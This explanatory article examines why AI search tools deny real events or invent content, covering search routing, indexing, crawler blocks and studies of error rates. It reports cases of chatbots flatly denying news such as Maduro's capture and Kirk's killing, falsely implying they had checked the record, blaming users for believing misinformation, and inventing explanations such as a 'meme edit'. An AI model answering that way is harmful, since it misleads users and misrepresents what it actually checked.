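# Why AI search tools deny or invent online content they cannot find

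## How does an AI search tool produce an answer?

An AI search tool is a chatbot or search page in which a language model writes the answer and can draw on web results. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and the AI summaries at the top of Google Search. These tools sometimes deny something real. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) discusses the episode. The tools also sometimes make the opposite mistake, explaining fluently and in detail a phrase or event that nobody had heard of before the user typed it. Both mistakes come from the same sequence of steps, which this section traces using the question "What is the meme about X that started this week?", where X is a person,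 animal or catchphrase.

### Memory, and the decision to search

When the question arrives, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. (The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.) That knowledge ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model's training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. No model on sale has a cutoff recent enough to cover a meme that started this week. *GPT-6 Astra*, a model specification page from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, so the model was at least two months behind on its first day. Anthropic also promises not to retire it before September 2027, when the gap will exceed a year.

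Parametric knowledge alone can still answer some questions about fresh topics. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026. On the questions about the US and Canada, the chatbots answered 51–61% correctly with search off and 89–97% with search on. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%. Most of the gain over guessing probably comes from questions about new developments in familiar stories, where background knowledge narrows the options. Chatbots do worse from memory when they have no options to choose from. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, open questions about facts that had changed after training, such as a footballer's club. Without search, the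 model answered 24 of 103 correctly. A brand-new meme gives a model even less to reason from, since there may be no earlier story at all.

So the meme question needs a search, but whether one happens depends on routing, the automatic decision whether to search the web. In current developer tools, the model makes that decision from the wording of the prompt, according to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, lists triggers including recent events, current prices, facts about people or products that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. The model answers directly when the prompt calls for established facts, mathematics or creative writing. With Google's older Gemini models, the system could instead give each prompt a prediction score and compare it with a threshold set by the developer. If the score met or exceeded the threshold, the answer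 drew on Google Search. Otherwise, the model might still answer, but without search results.

Searching costs money and adds delay, so AI search tools do not do it for every query. Anthropic charges developers $10 per thousand searches, plus the price of processing the returned text. CJR points out that the companies do not disclose how their routing works, so it is unknown how they weigh that cost against the need for fresh information in their consumer apps.

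A phrase like "this week" should prompt a search, and it usually does. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after training, phrased with cues such as "currently". According to figures that Walters and colleagues quote from the paper, the models searched for 87.5–93.9% of the questions that needed it, and so answered between one in sixteen and one in eight without searching. A ChatGPT user can make sure it searches by selecting Search from the tools menu before sending the question.

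### Queries, the index and the list of results

If the tool does search, the model writes queries, which may look quite unlike the question. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on "drugs that target CCR8 for cancer". ChatGPT might first send a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, the much narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google uses the term "query fan-out" for a batch of related queries that the model issues at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes one query about herbicides, another about removing weeds without chemicals, and so on. The simplest of the three search modes that Microsoft offers developers forwards the user's words unchanged. For the meme, the first queries might be "X meme" and "X meme origin December 2026". A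 question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, according to Anthropic.

The tool sends its queries to an index, the stored collection of pages that a search engine can return. The index is smaller than the web, and a page enters it only after a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, has fetched it. Google can use a page in its AI answers only if the page is already in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet, a few lines from the page. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler, but even then does not guarantee that their pages will appear. A public page can therefore open normally in any browser even when the tool has no way to find it.

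Retrieval means finding pages in an index and passing them, or parts of them, to the model. The model first receives a ranked list. In Anthropic's version, each entry includes the page's address, title, date of last update and some of its content. How much trust a list deserves depends on search recall, the probability that a search returns a relevant page, given that the thing asked about exists. Search recall is close to one within hours of a president's capture, but it may be close to zero for a joke posted in a single forum thread. Neither the user nor the model can determine search recall from the results.

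Many denials start with an empty list of search results. Anthropic's tool returns an error when a search cannot run, for instance because of a rate limit or an internal fault. When a search runs but matches nothing, the tool returns an empty list and no error. This happens whether the meme has no pages anywhere, has pages that the index lacks, or has indexed pages that the query missed. A full list may not show whether the meme exists either, because all the results may be pages about X that don't mention it.

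### Reading and writing

Next the model either answers from the snippets or opens some of the pages behind them. OpenAI's tool has three separate actions: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. The last two work only with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Models often skip the pages. When Walters and colleagues ran Luna with its normal web search, it opened no page in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. They then gave Luna and six other model set-ups the same fixed list of ten results for each fact. The share of cases with no page opened ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across the seven set-ups, and Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so how often a model skips the pages depends on the search environment as well as the model.

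The version of a page that the tool reads may also differ from what a person would see. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, planted secret codes in test pages on their own servers and asked commercial tools to report them. None of the tools read text that appears only after a page runs JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their content. The tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of Grok) also answered from stored copies of pages, which could lag behind the live version by 30 minutes to a day or more. This delay may matter a good deal for a new page that is still being corrected, such as one documenting a meme. Some tools trim the material further. In recent versions of Anthropic's search, Claude writes and runs a short program to filter the results, and only the filtered results reach the model as it composes the reply.

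The model can search again or write a response. The response can be a description of the meme, a denial that it exists, or an abstention, which gives no answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient and includes that explanation. Walters and colleagues allowed abstention in their experiment by ending most prompts with a fixed answer line that could be filled in with "CANNOT VERIFY". Ordinary chat has no such line, so whether and how to abstain is left to the model.

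Citations can help show whether an AI tool searched the web for an answer. OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references, while a fuller list, which is often longer, gives every address the model consulted. An answer drawn only from parametric knowledge has no retrieved page to cite, but a missing citation does not prove that the tool didn't search. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested had search available and were instructed to cite their sources, yet the share of replies with at least one web address ranged from 84.7% to 98.3%. OpenAI also warns ChatGPT users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

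By this stage, the reply to the meme question could have gone wrong in the routing decision, the wording of the queries, the coverage of the index, the ranking of the results, the choice of pages to open, the extraction of their text, or the model's use of that text. The user sees only the final paragraph and perhaps a few links, and can seldom tell from these where an error occurred.

### False denial and fabrication

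A false denial is a statement that something real does not exist or did not happen. A fabrication is an invented fact or explanation that no source supports. A stale answer was once true but no longer is, as when a tool names a chief executive who left in the spring. A stale answer can also be a false denial. If a president is captured after the model's training data ends, a tool that replies "he has not been captured" is presenting old information as a correction. A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question. The example question contains one if no meme about X started this week, and the tool should then challenge it, but if the meme is real, the same challenge is a false denial.

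The table sets the possible states of the world against the possible replies.

| State of the world | Reply describes the meme | Reply denies that it exists | Reply says that nothing was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meme exists and the index holds pages about it | Correct, if the description matches the pages | **Error: false denial** | No false statement, but a missed answer |
| The meme exists and the index holds no page about it | **Error: fabrication**, unless the description comes from training data | **Error: false denial** | Correct abstention |
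| The meme does not exist | **Error: fabrication** | Correct | Correct abstention |

A description in the top row can still be a fabrication if the model invents an origin story that the pages do not contain. A guess in the middle row might be right, but it would still have no support, and the user could not tell it from a wrong one. The exception for training data applies to older memes and hardly ever to one from this week. The reply in the top right cell is honest but unhelpful. A tool that always gave it would never deny or invent anything, but people would have no reason to use it.

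The model does not observe which row applies. An empty list is possible in every row, so whatever the model writes next has to fit all of them.

### Recent content and obscure content

New topics and niche topics are hard for different reasons. Recent content appears after a model is trained, so the model's parametric knowledge cannot cover it, and the search index may not include it yet. Both problems shrink with time, as crawlers reach the pages and later models train on them. Prominent events are rarely missing from the index. The best chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered 95.6% of its questions correctly, most of them about events less than a day old. That figure somewhat overstates how well the tools perform, because the BBC is easy to find on the web and because accuracy fell by 16–17 points on average when the researchers removed the answer options. Even so, search handles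 recent events well when many outlets cover the same event and the tool actually runs the search.

Obscure content may be years old, and it may have appeared in the training data only once or never. Only a handful of pages mention it, so a search has few chances to find one, and waiting does not improve them. Deciding whether to search may also be harder. A question about a forum joke from 2011 contains no "this week" or "currently" to prompt a search, so the model has to detect in some other way that its training data does not cover the joke.

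The BBC questions all came from same-day reporting, so they give some idea of how obscurity affects search, apart from a story's age. Of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 581 were cases in which the tool retrieved nothing sufficiently relevant, and these clustered around hyper-local details and little-known names. In Hindi, they often involved incidents in villages or remarks by people whom English-language media seldom cover. Search tools may also index Hindi pages less well, so the figure does not cleanly isolate the effect of obscurity, but it fits the idea that a story can be hard to find for reasons other than its age.

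A meme in its first week is usually both recent and obscure. No model has trained on it, and the few pages that explain it may not be in the search index yet. If the meme spreads, news sites and reference pages cover it, and AI search tools then have much less trouble with it. Most memes never spread that far, so they stay obscure even after they stop being new.

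## When have AI tools denied things that were real, and how often does it happen?

Most well-documented false denials concern major news events rather than memes, probably because more people can recognize the error. When a tool denies that US forces captured a president, millions of people know the reply is wrong, and some of them are journalists. Perhaps a few dozen people could tell that a tool was wrong to deny that a forum joke exists, and few of them would publish the exchange. News cases are therefore good evidence of what a denial looks like, but not of which topics the tools deny most.

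### Memes, slang and forum threads

Nobody seems to have published a well-documented case of a tool denying that a named meme, slang term or forum thread existed when Reddit, a news site or Know Your Meme (an online encyclopedia of memes) covered it. The opposite error, explaining something that doesn't exist, is much easier to document because anyone can make up an idiom and ask a tool what it means. To document a denial, someone has to save the reply and show that a page about the meme was already online.

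A user who gets such a reply usually has only a screenshot of it, which proves little. Screenshots are easy to edit, and even a genuine one doesn't show whether a search ran, what the user typed earlier in the conversation, or how many attempts it took to get that answer. It also doesn't show what the index held at the time, so readers can't tell whether the search missed the page or the model ignored it.

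In the closest recorded case, Google's AI denied that a government body had ever existed. Gizmodo's *Google Is Telling People DOGE Never Existed* reports that a user of the social network Bluesky searched for the number of deaths caused by cuts made by DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency that Elon Musk ran. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, called the agency "fictional" and traced it to "a political satire or conspiracy theory". Gizmodo got the same result from similar searches, which makes this better evidence than a single screenshot. The answer linked to several pages, so a search had clearly run. One of those pages, from the Democrats on the House budget committee, describes DOGE as "an organization in the Executive Office of the President". Its title calls it the "so-called" DOGE, and some commentators call DOGE fake, meaning that it is not a proper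 agency. The model may have taken such remarks literally, but this is a guess. Google admitted that the answer was "clearly incorrect" but did not explain the error.

In a milder kind of denial, Google's AI Overviews could dismiss a slang word coined a few days earlier as a typo. These overviews often appear even when Google Search matches no pages or takes the query for a typo, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*. One such overview suggested that the query was "a typo or random keyboard input".

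Tests on new words and memes suggest that a tool has little information about them when it does not search. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that entered online news from 2020 onward, such as *hokangseu*, a blend of "hotel" and "vacance" that means a staycation at a hotel. The models had to pick the missing word in a sentence, recover the source words of a blend, sort words into categories and write dictionary definitions. On most tasks the average score was about 30–50 out of 100. Most of the models came out after most of the words did, so the knowledge cutoff cannot fully explain the low scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that the words' rarity also contributes.

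Memes show a similar pattern. In *AVMeme Exam* (2026), a test built on audio and video clips, models did best on memes that originated between 1980 and 2000, and worse on those from before 1980 or after 2020. The weaker results on older memes fit the idea that models struggle with material that has little online coverage, as well as with recent material. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, found that models could explain the meaning of some Chinese phrase memes but consistently struggled to identify their origins.

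A low score on such tests does not necessarily mean that a model denied that a word exists, though. A model would lose points on KoNeoBench's definition task either for calling a word nonexistent or for inventing a meaning for it.

### The capture of Maduro

The best-documented denial concerns the US capture of Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, WIRED asked Perplexity and the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and claimed, among other things, that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the user's belief to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces long passages of WIRED's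 report.

Perplexity replied that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the premise of the question, and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR calls this reply technically accurate because it includes a date. That is generous, since Perplexity also said, without giving a date, that there had been no such invasion. An attentive reader might have taken "late 2025" as a sign that the tool was using old material, but the warning about misinformation suggests instead that the claims were false.

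WIRED put the same question to several products at about the same time, which made its test a small experiment. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that accurate news reports were already online when WIRED asked, and that Claude and Gemini, both free products, did not make the mistake. ChatGPT answered correctly when Marcus tried it a couple of hours later, and he inferred that OpenAI had patched the problem. But ChatGPT may instead have searched the second time, as it did when CJR's Tow Center repeated the question two days later.

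ChatGPT was still denying Maduro's capture to at least one user months afterward. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reprints a long exchange in which the blogger listed sources including CNN, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress, and ChatGPT still denied the capture. The trouble had begun when the blogger asked about Facebook memes claiming that Japan, under prime minister Sanae Takaichi, was about to bar visitors with Israeli passports. ChatGPT called the claim false and added that Takaichi was not prime minister, although she had held the office since October. It was judging the memes' claim, not whether the memes existed, so this is not the missing meme case either.

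The same post reprints an essay by Abe Gurko, a blogger for the *Times of Israel*, who was using ChatGPT as an editor in April 2026. ChatGPT told him that Eric Adams was the mayor of New York, more than three months after Zohran Mamdani took office. It eventually conceded, but when Gurko showed it his finished essay about the argument, it told him he could not publish the piece because Adams was still the mayor. The transcripts are more informative than a screenshot, but they do not show whether ChatGPT ran a search. As some corroboration, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded the same mistake about Mamdani in a different product, Grok.

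### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on September 10, 2025, and Kirk's death became public that day. The next day, Perplexity's account on X, which automatically answers other users' posts, replied that a post seemed to contain "some misinformation, as Charlie Kirk is still alive". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reproduces the reply.

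Grok made a different kind of error on X, where users were asking it about videos of the shooting itself. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that when a user asked soon after the shooting whether Kirk could have survived, Grok replied that he "survives this one easily". When people objected, it called the video "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever". In another exchange, it acknowledged that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still called the matter a meme. By the next morning, Grok seemed to accept that Kirk was dead, but it still referred to a "meme video" that it said was unrelated. The footage was real, and Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, found no evidence of tampering in several of the circulating videos he analyzed.

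The first of these replies came while the facts were still unclear. The reply that mentions the confirmations is harder to excuse, because Grok had the correct information and included it alongside the wrong conclusion, so better search would not have prevented the error.

During the same days, Grok also accepted claims too readily. It named a retired banker, Michael Mallinson, as the suspect and attributed this to CNN, the *New York Times* and Fox News. None of them had reported it, and Mallinson said he was in Toronto at the time. So a general tendency to doubt surprising claims would not explain Grok's errors.

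### The denials of July 2024

Earlier AI products made the same kind of error. On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Hours later, reporters asked Perplexity "Was Trump shot?" and it answered that there were no reports of anyone "being shot or injured", according to The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024). The answer also gave accurate details of the incident, with links. ChatGPT called rumors of an assassination attempt misinformation. Eight days later, President Biden left the presidential race, and in the following hour almost all the chatbots the *Post* asked either said he had not or declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the exception and had the news almost immediately.

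Meta tried to prevent false answers about the shooting by having its assistant, Meta AI, refuse to discuss it. People complained about the refusals. Kaplan (2024), a Meta vice president, admitted in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the assistant still gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, sometimes asserting that the shooting had not happened.

These cases are weak evidence of how today's tools perform. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Post* at the time that ChatGPT was not a real-time product, but all the major chatbots now advertise web search. The cases are still useful for comparing how long denials last.

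| Event | Tool that denied it | Time of the denial | First correct answer on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Trump's rally, July 13, 2024 | ChatGPT | Five hours later | The next day | The Washington Post |
| Shooting at Trump's rally, July 13, 2024 | Perplexity | Hours later | Later the same day | The Washington Post |
| Biden's withdrawal, July 21, 2024 | ChatGPT | Immediately | An hour later | The Washington Post |
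| Killing of Kirk, September 10, 2025 | Grok on X | The same day | The next morning, in part | Engadget |
| Killing of Kirk, September 10, 2025 | Perplexity on X | The next day | None on record | NewsGuard |
| Capture of Maduro, January 3, 2026 | ChatGPT | Hours later | A couple of hours after the denial | Marcus |
| Start of Mamdani's term, January 1, 2026 | ChatGPT | More than three months later | Conceded during the argument, then denied again | In That Howling Infinite |

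A delay in indexing news pages cannot explain the Mamdani case, although it might explain a denial made within an hour or two of an event. By April 2026, any search for the mayor of New York would have returned many pages naming him, so either no search ran or the model did not use the results.

### How a false denial is worded

The replies are similar across products and years. They usually open with a flat denial, such as "That didn't happen", and don't mention that the tool's information might be old. Many then explain why the user is supposedly confused. ChatGPT blamed headlines and sanctions in January, and indictments, bounties and rumors of coups in April. Grok blamed a comic video that it had invented. The details in these explanations can be true, which makes the false conclusion sound well informed. For example, the US really had indicted Maduro and offered a bounty for him. The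 tools often add a warning about misinformation. CJR argues that these answers may persuade users that someone has manipulated them, which would do more harm than a plain mistake.

Several of the replies also read as if the tool had searched for evidence. Perplexity cited the lack of "credible reporting or official records", and ChatGPT told the blogger in April that the arrest was not "part of the verifiable record". If no search ran, the claim about the record is itself a fabrication, separate from the denial it supports.

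In the April transcript, ChatGPT also argued that the seizure of a head of state would dominate every front page and set off emergency sessions at the United Nations, that none of this had occurred, and that the claim must therefore be false. The first step is sensible, but ChatGPT had no basis for the second unless it had seen front pages from January 2026.

Some denials are hedged. In July 2024 Perplexity wrongly said that Biden did not have Covid, but added that the health of public figures can change rapidly. Journalists and bloggers have good reason to publish the most emphatic replies they get, so hedged denials may be more common than the published cases suggest.

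### How often it happens

No one appears to have measured how often AI search tools deny real things. Two error counts from 2026 come closest, but neither separates false denials from other errors.

The larger one comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that analyzed Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. Oumi typed questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions compiled by OpenAI, into Google Search and captured the overviews. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the known correct one, and Oumi's own model checked every claim against the passages the overview cited. Each of the two rounds covered 4,326 searches, according to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3.

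But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. In the second round, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi could not see everything that Google gives the model, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily invented. It may come from a part of the page that the overview did not cite, or from what the model learned in training.

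Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, that one AI was grading another, and that people do not search for the kinds of things in the test. Oumi responded to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz the complaint about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", but he approved of testing the product through its ordinary search page.

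In measuring false denials, the choice of questions matters more than the grading. Every SimpleQA question has a single, undisputed, unchanging answer, which rules out breaking news and this week's memes. An overview that denied something existed would count as wrong, just as a wrong date or misspelled name would. The question writers also kept only questions that had made an older OpenAI model give false answers, so the set is probably harder than everyday searches. The rate of denials about new or obscure topics could therefore be higher or lower than the 9% error rate.

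The same difficulty affects the most widely quoted number from the analysis, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The *Times* article, which the Miami Herald also carried, gets this number by combining Oumi's result with Google's five trillion searches a year. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, which Ortiz notes is false, and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA. The article also describes a user who found a *Daily Mail* headline about Hulk Hogan's death directly beneath a Google answer that contradicted it. Oumi's questions would not have caught an error about such recent news.

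From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters tested Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models on real claims that were circulating. They asked a neutrally worded question about each claim shortly before publishing a fact check, and again afterward. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

Its list of errors does allow a rough count of denials. Four of the 39 entries deny something real:

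- Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.
- It repeated this after Full Fact had published its article.
- Grok said that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales, when it had.
- Grok said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. This came in the second round of questions, in the same answer that corrected an earlier error about him.

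Most of the other entries involve a tool accepting a fake image as real or attaching genuine footage to the wrong event. Full Fact asks about claims it suspects are false, so the tools had many chances to accept a fake and few to deny something real. The entries therefore don't show that tools accept falsehoods ten times as often as they deny truths. Testing the same models on genuine but little-known memes would reverse that balance and could produce a very different mix of errors.

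The companies also disputed whether the test reflected their products. Full Fact reached the models through developer channels, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later retest. That retest took place after Full Fact contacted Google, and probably after many of the fact checks were online, so it does not show how the website would have responded when the claims were new.

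Neither count includes Claude Fable 5.1 or any other model released in the second half of 2026. Oumi's last round used Gemini 3, and the newest model Full Fact names is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes overall, as Gemini 3 did in Oumi's test. But a larger share of Gemini 3's correct answers lacked full support than before, so a better overall score would not show that false denials had become rarer.

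## Why does a search tool fail to find a page that exists?

An AI search tool can miss an existing page because it never runs a search, or because its search doesn't return the page. These failures need different remedies, since a larger index doesn't help if the tool never searches it.

### Searches that never run

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a Columbia University research center and CJR partner, investigated why ChatGPT had denied Maduro's capture when WIRED asked about it. On January 5, 2026, two days after the raid, the center asked ChatGPT the same question. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and that a model limited only by its knowledge cutoff would have repeated the outdated answer. The more likely problem was that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched the web.

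The retest is good evidence that old training data was not the whole problem, but it does not prove that no search ran on January 3. OpenAI may have changed the routing in between, as Marcus suspected. Many more pages about the raid also existed by January 5, so even a poor search would have found some. But Claude and Gemini had the news on the morning of the raid, so pages were already available to some tools. A missed search remains the most likely cause.

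WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and WIRED said such tools are "likely to be stuck in the past". CJR replies that if a company advertises real-time search and its tool fails to use it for a plain question about current events, that is "a product defect". The two explanations are compatible, because without a search the tool relied on knowledge from before its cutoff, when Maduro was still in power. WIRED and CJR disagree about who should have prevented the error, and CJR has the stronger case because users can neither see nor control the signals that determine whether a search runs.

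Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave WIRED a more specific reason for the company's wrong answer, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and so may have answered from old data. If so, routing depends on more than whether a question needs fresh information. A question might look suspicious because it describes an improbable event, but CJR does not report what triggered the flag.

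The cost of searching adds up across users. At list prices, the searches in Kale's tests added about one cent to each question. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so one extra search a week for each of them would cost $8 million a week at that price, though OpenAI's internal cost is probably lower. Constant searching can also make some answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

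### How often models skip a search they need

Kale built two sets of questions to test these decisions. One has 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, where a search is optional. The other has the 288 questions whose answers had changed since training. Kale made these by rewriting questions such as "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" to ask who holds the post now. The models could run up to two searches per question, and the prompt did not encourage them to search.

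The table shows the results for the 288 questions that needed a search. The last column comes from a separate test in which Kale's own program ran a Google search for every question, then had the model summarize the titles and snippets of the top two results and answer from that summary.

| Model | Questions on which it searched | Correct with built-in search | Correct with Google's top two results |
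|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

When a model did not search, it got every one of these questions wrong. Skipped searches account for about 40% of GPT-5 mini's errors but only 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so most errors came after a search had run.

Kale also asked the models how confident they were, since low confidence could be a useful signal to search. On the 783 older questions with search off, stated confidence matched accuracy fairly well, with an average gap of 0.08–0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. With search on, accuracy rose but the gap widened to 0.17–0.27, because the models became overconfident. A system that used stated confidence alone to decide when to search would therefore work less well in products that offer search.

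Kale's questions contained words such as "currently", which make it fairly obvious that a search is needed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested what happens without such words in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026). They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models were trained, and 200 on textbook knowledge. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent".

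GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a time cue and 82% of those without one, and Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%. Both searched on only 1% of the textbook questions, so they could tell the two sets apart, but they relied partly on the wording. This matters for memes because a question about a strange phrase often doesn't indicate when the phrase appeared.

Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, searched on only 20% of the news questions. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 questions it answered without searching, so it often seemed to lack the answer but still did not search. It was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, but Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction and searched far more. The study is small, with one run per question, and the researchers thought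 of the comparison by time cue only after collecting the results. They also could not reliably measure searches for the Gemini and Claude models they tested.

Companies can influence the decision through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues quote two published examples. In one, xAI tells Grok that it has "no strict knowledge cutoff". In the other, Anthropic gives Claude a cutoff date and tells it to direct people to web search when its information may be out of date. xAI's instruction could plausibly encourage a model to rely on its memory, but nobody has isolated the effect, and Grok did very well in Suzgun and colleagues' test with search on.

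### Pages that have not reached the index

New pages take time to reach the index. The delay is short for major news, judging by the chatbots' scores on same-day BBC stories. There seems to be no comparable published measurement for small sites or new forum threads, where a meme's first pages are likely to be.

Crawling a site can take days. For *SemioMeme*, Sherratt, Elayan and Dethlefs (2026) wrote a program to copy 16,707 entries from Know Your Meme. It waited 31 seconds between pages to avoid burdening the site, and a full pass took about five days. A commercial search engine can work much faster and visit new pages first, but it has far more sites to cover.

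Some tools work from older material by design. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organizations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT uses stored pages instead of searching the live web. With this setting on, ChatGPT could miss a page published this morning even if OpenAI's ordinary search would find it.

A page about a meme may also appear late. Know Your Meme accepts entries from its users and marks them as submissions until its editors confirm them. Sherratt and colleagues found that 3,917 entries marked as submissions in February 2023 had been confirmed by July 2025. Submissions often have little documentation, so finding one may still provide little information about where the meme came from. If nobody has written an entry yet, the search finds nothing, even though thousands of people may be sharing the meme.

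### Blocked crawlers and licensing

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay out with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. It works only if the crawler follows it. AI companies often run separate crawlers for collecting training data and for search, so a site can block one and allow the other.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6% barred OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, while 6.0–6.5% barred each of the crawlers that Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic use for search or to fetch pages for a user. Google's ordinary search crawler was fully blocked by 4.0%. By this measure, AI search tools can reach only slightly less of the web than Google can.

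Blocking rates vary by topic, however. More than 14% of entertainment sites and of news and politics sites barred GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites. If blocks on search crawlers follow the same pattern, they are most common on the sites most likely to cover a meme or a news event.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Many of those blocks may apply only to training crawlers, but where they also cover search crawlers, a search tool may find rumors about an event more easily than reporting that confirms it happened.

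A site can also disappear from a tool's results without its owner intending it. OpenAI tells owners who want to appear in ChatGPT search to make sure their hosting company or content delivery network (a service that distributes copies of a site) also allows OpenAI's crawler. An owner who changes only robots.txt may not notice that the host still blocks the crawler.

Tools can differ widely in their access to a site. The BBC, for example, restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against Perplexity for using its content without permission. Every tool in the audit received the same questions, all drawn from BBC stories. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the audit, gives rates of 4.1% and 6.9% for the two Gemini models, 0.2% for GPT-5, and zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Suzgun and colleagues suspect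 that these differences reflect which companies respect the BBC's restrictions as much as how well each tool searches.

Even so, Claude answered 90.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 85.0%, because other outlets had reported the same facts. A search tool has no such alternative source when it can't find the only forum thread that explains a joke.

### Reddit and other closed platforms

Discussion of a new meme often begins on social platforms, which have become harder for outsiders to search. Reddit, the best-documented case, has a paid deal that gives Google access to its posts. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports counterclaims in a court case alleging that the deal shut out everyone else, and that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to Reddit on July 1, 2024. If these allegations are true, a tool that relied on one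 of those search engines could miss a Reddit thread that Google shows on its first page.

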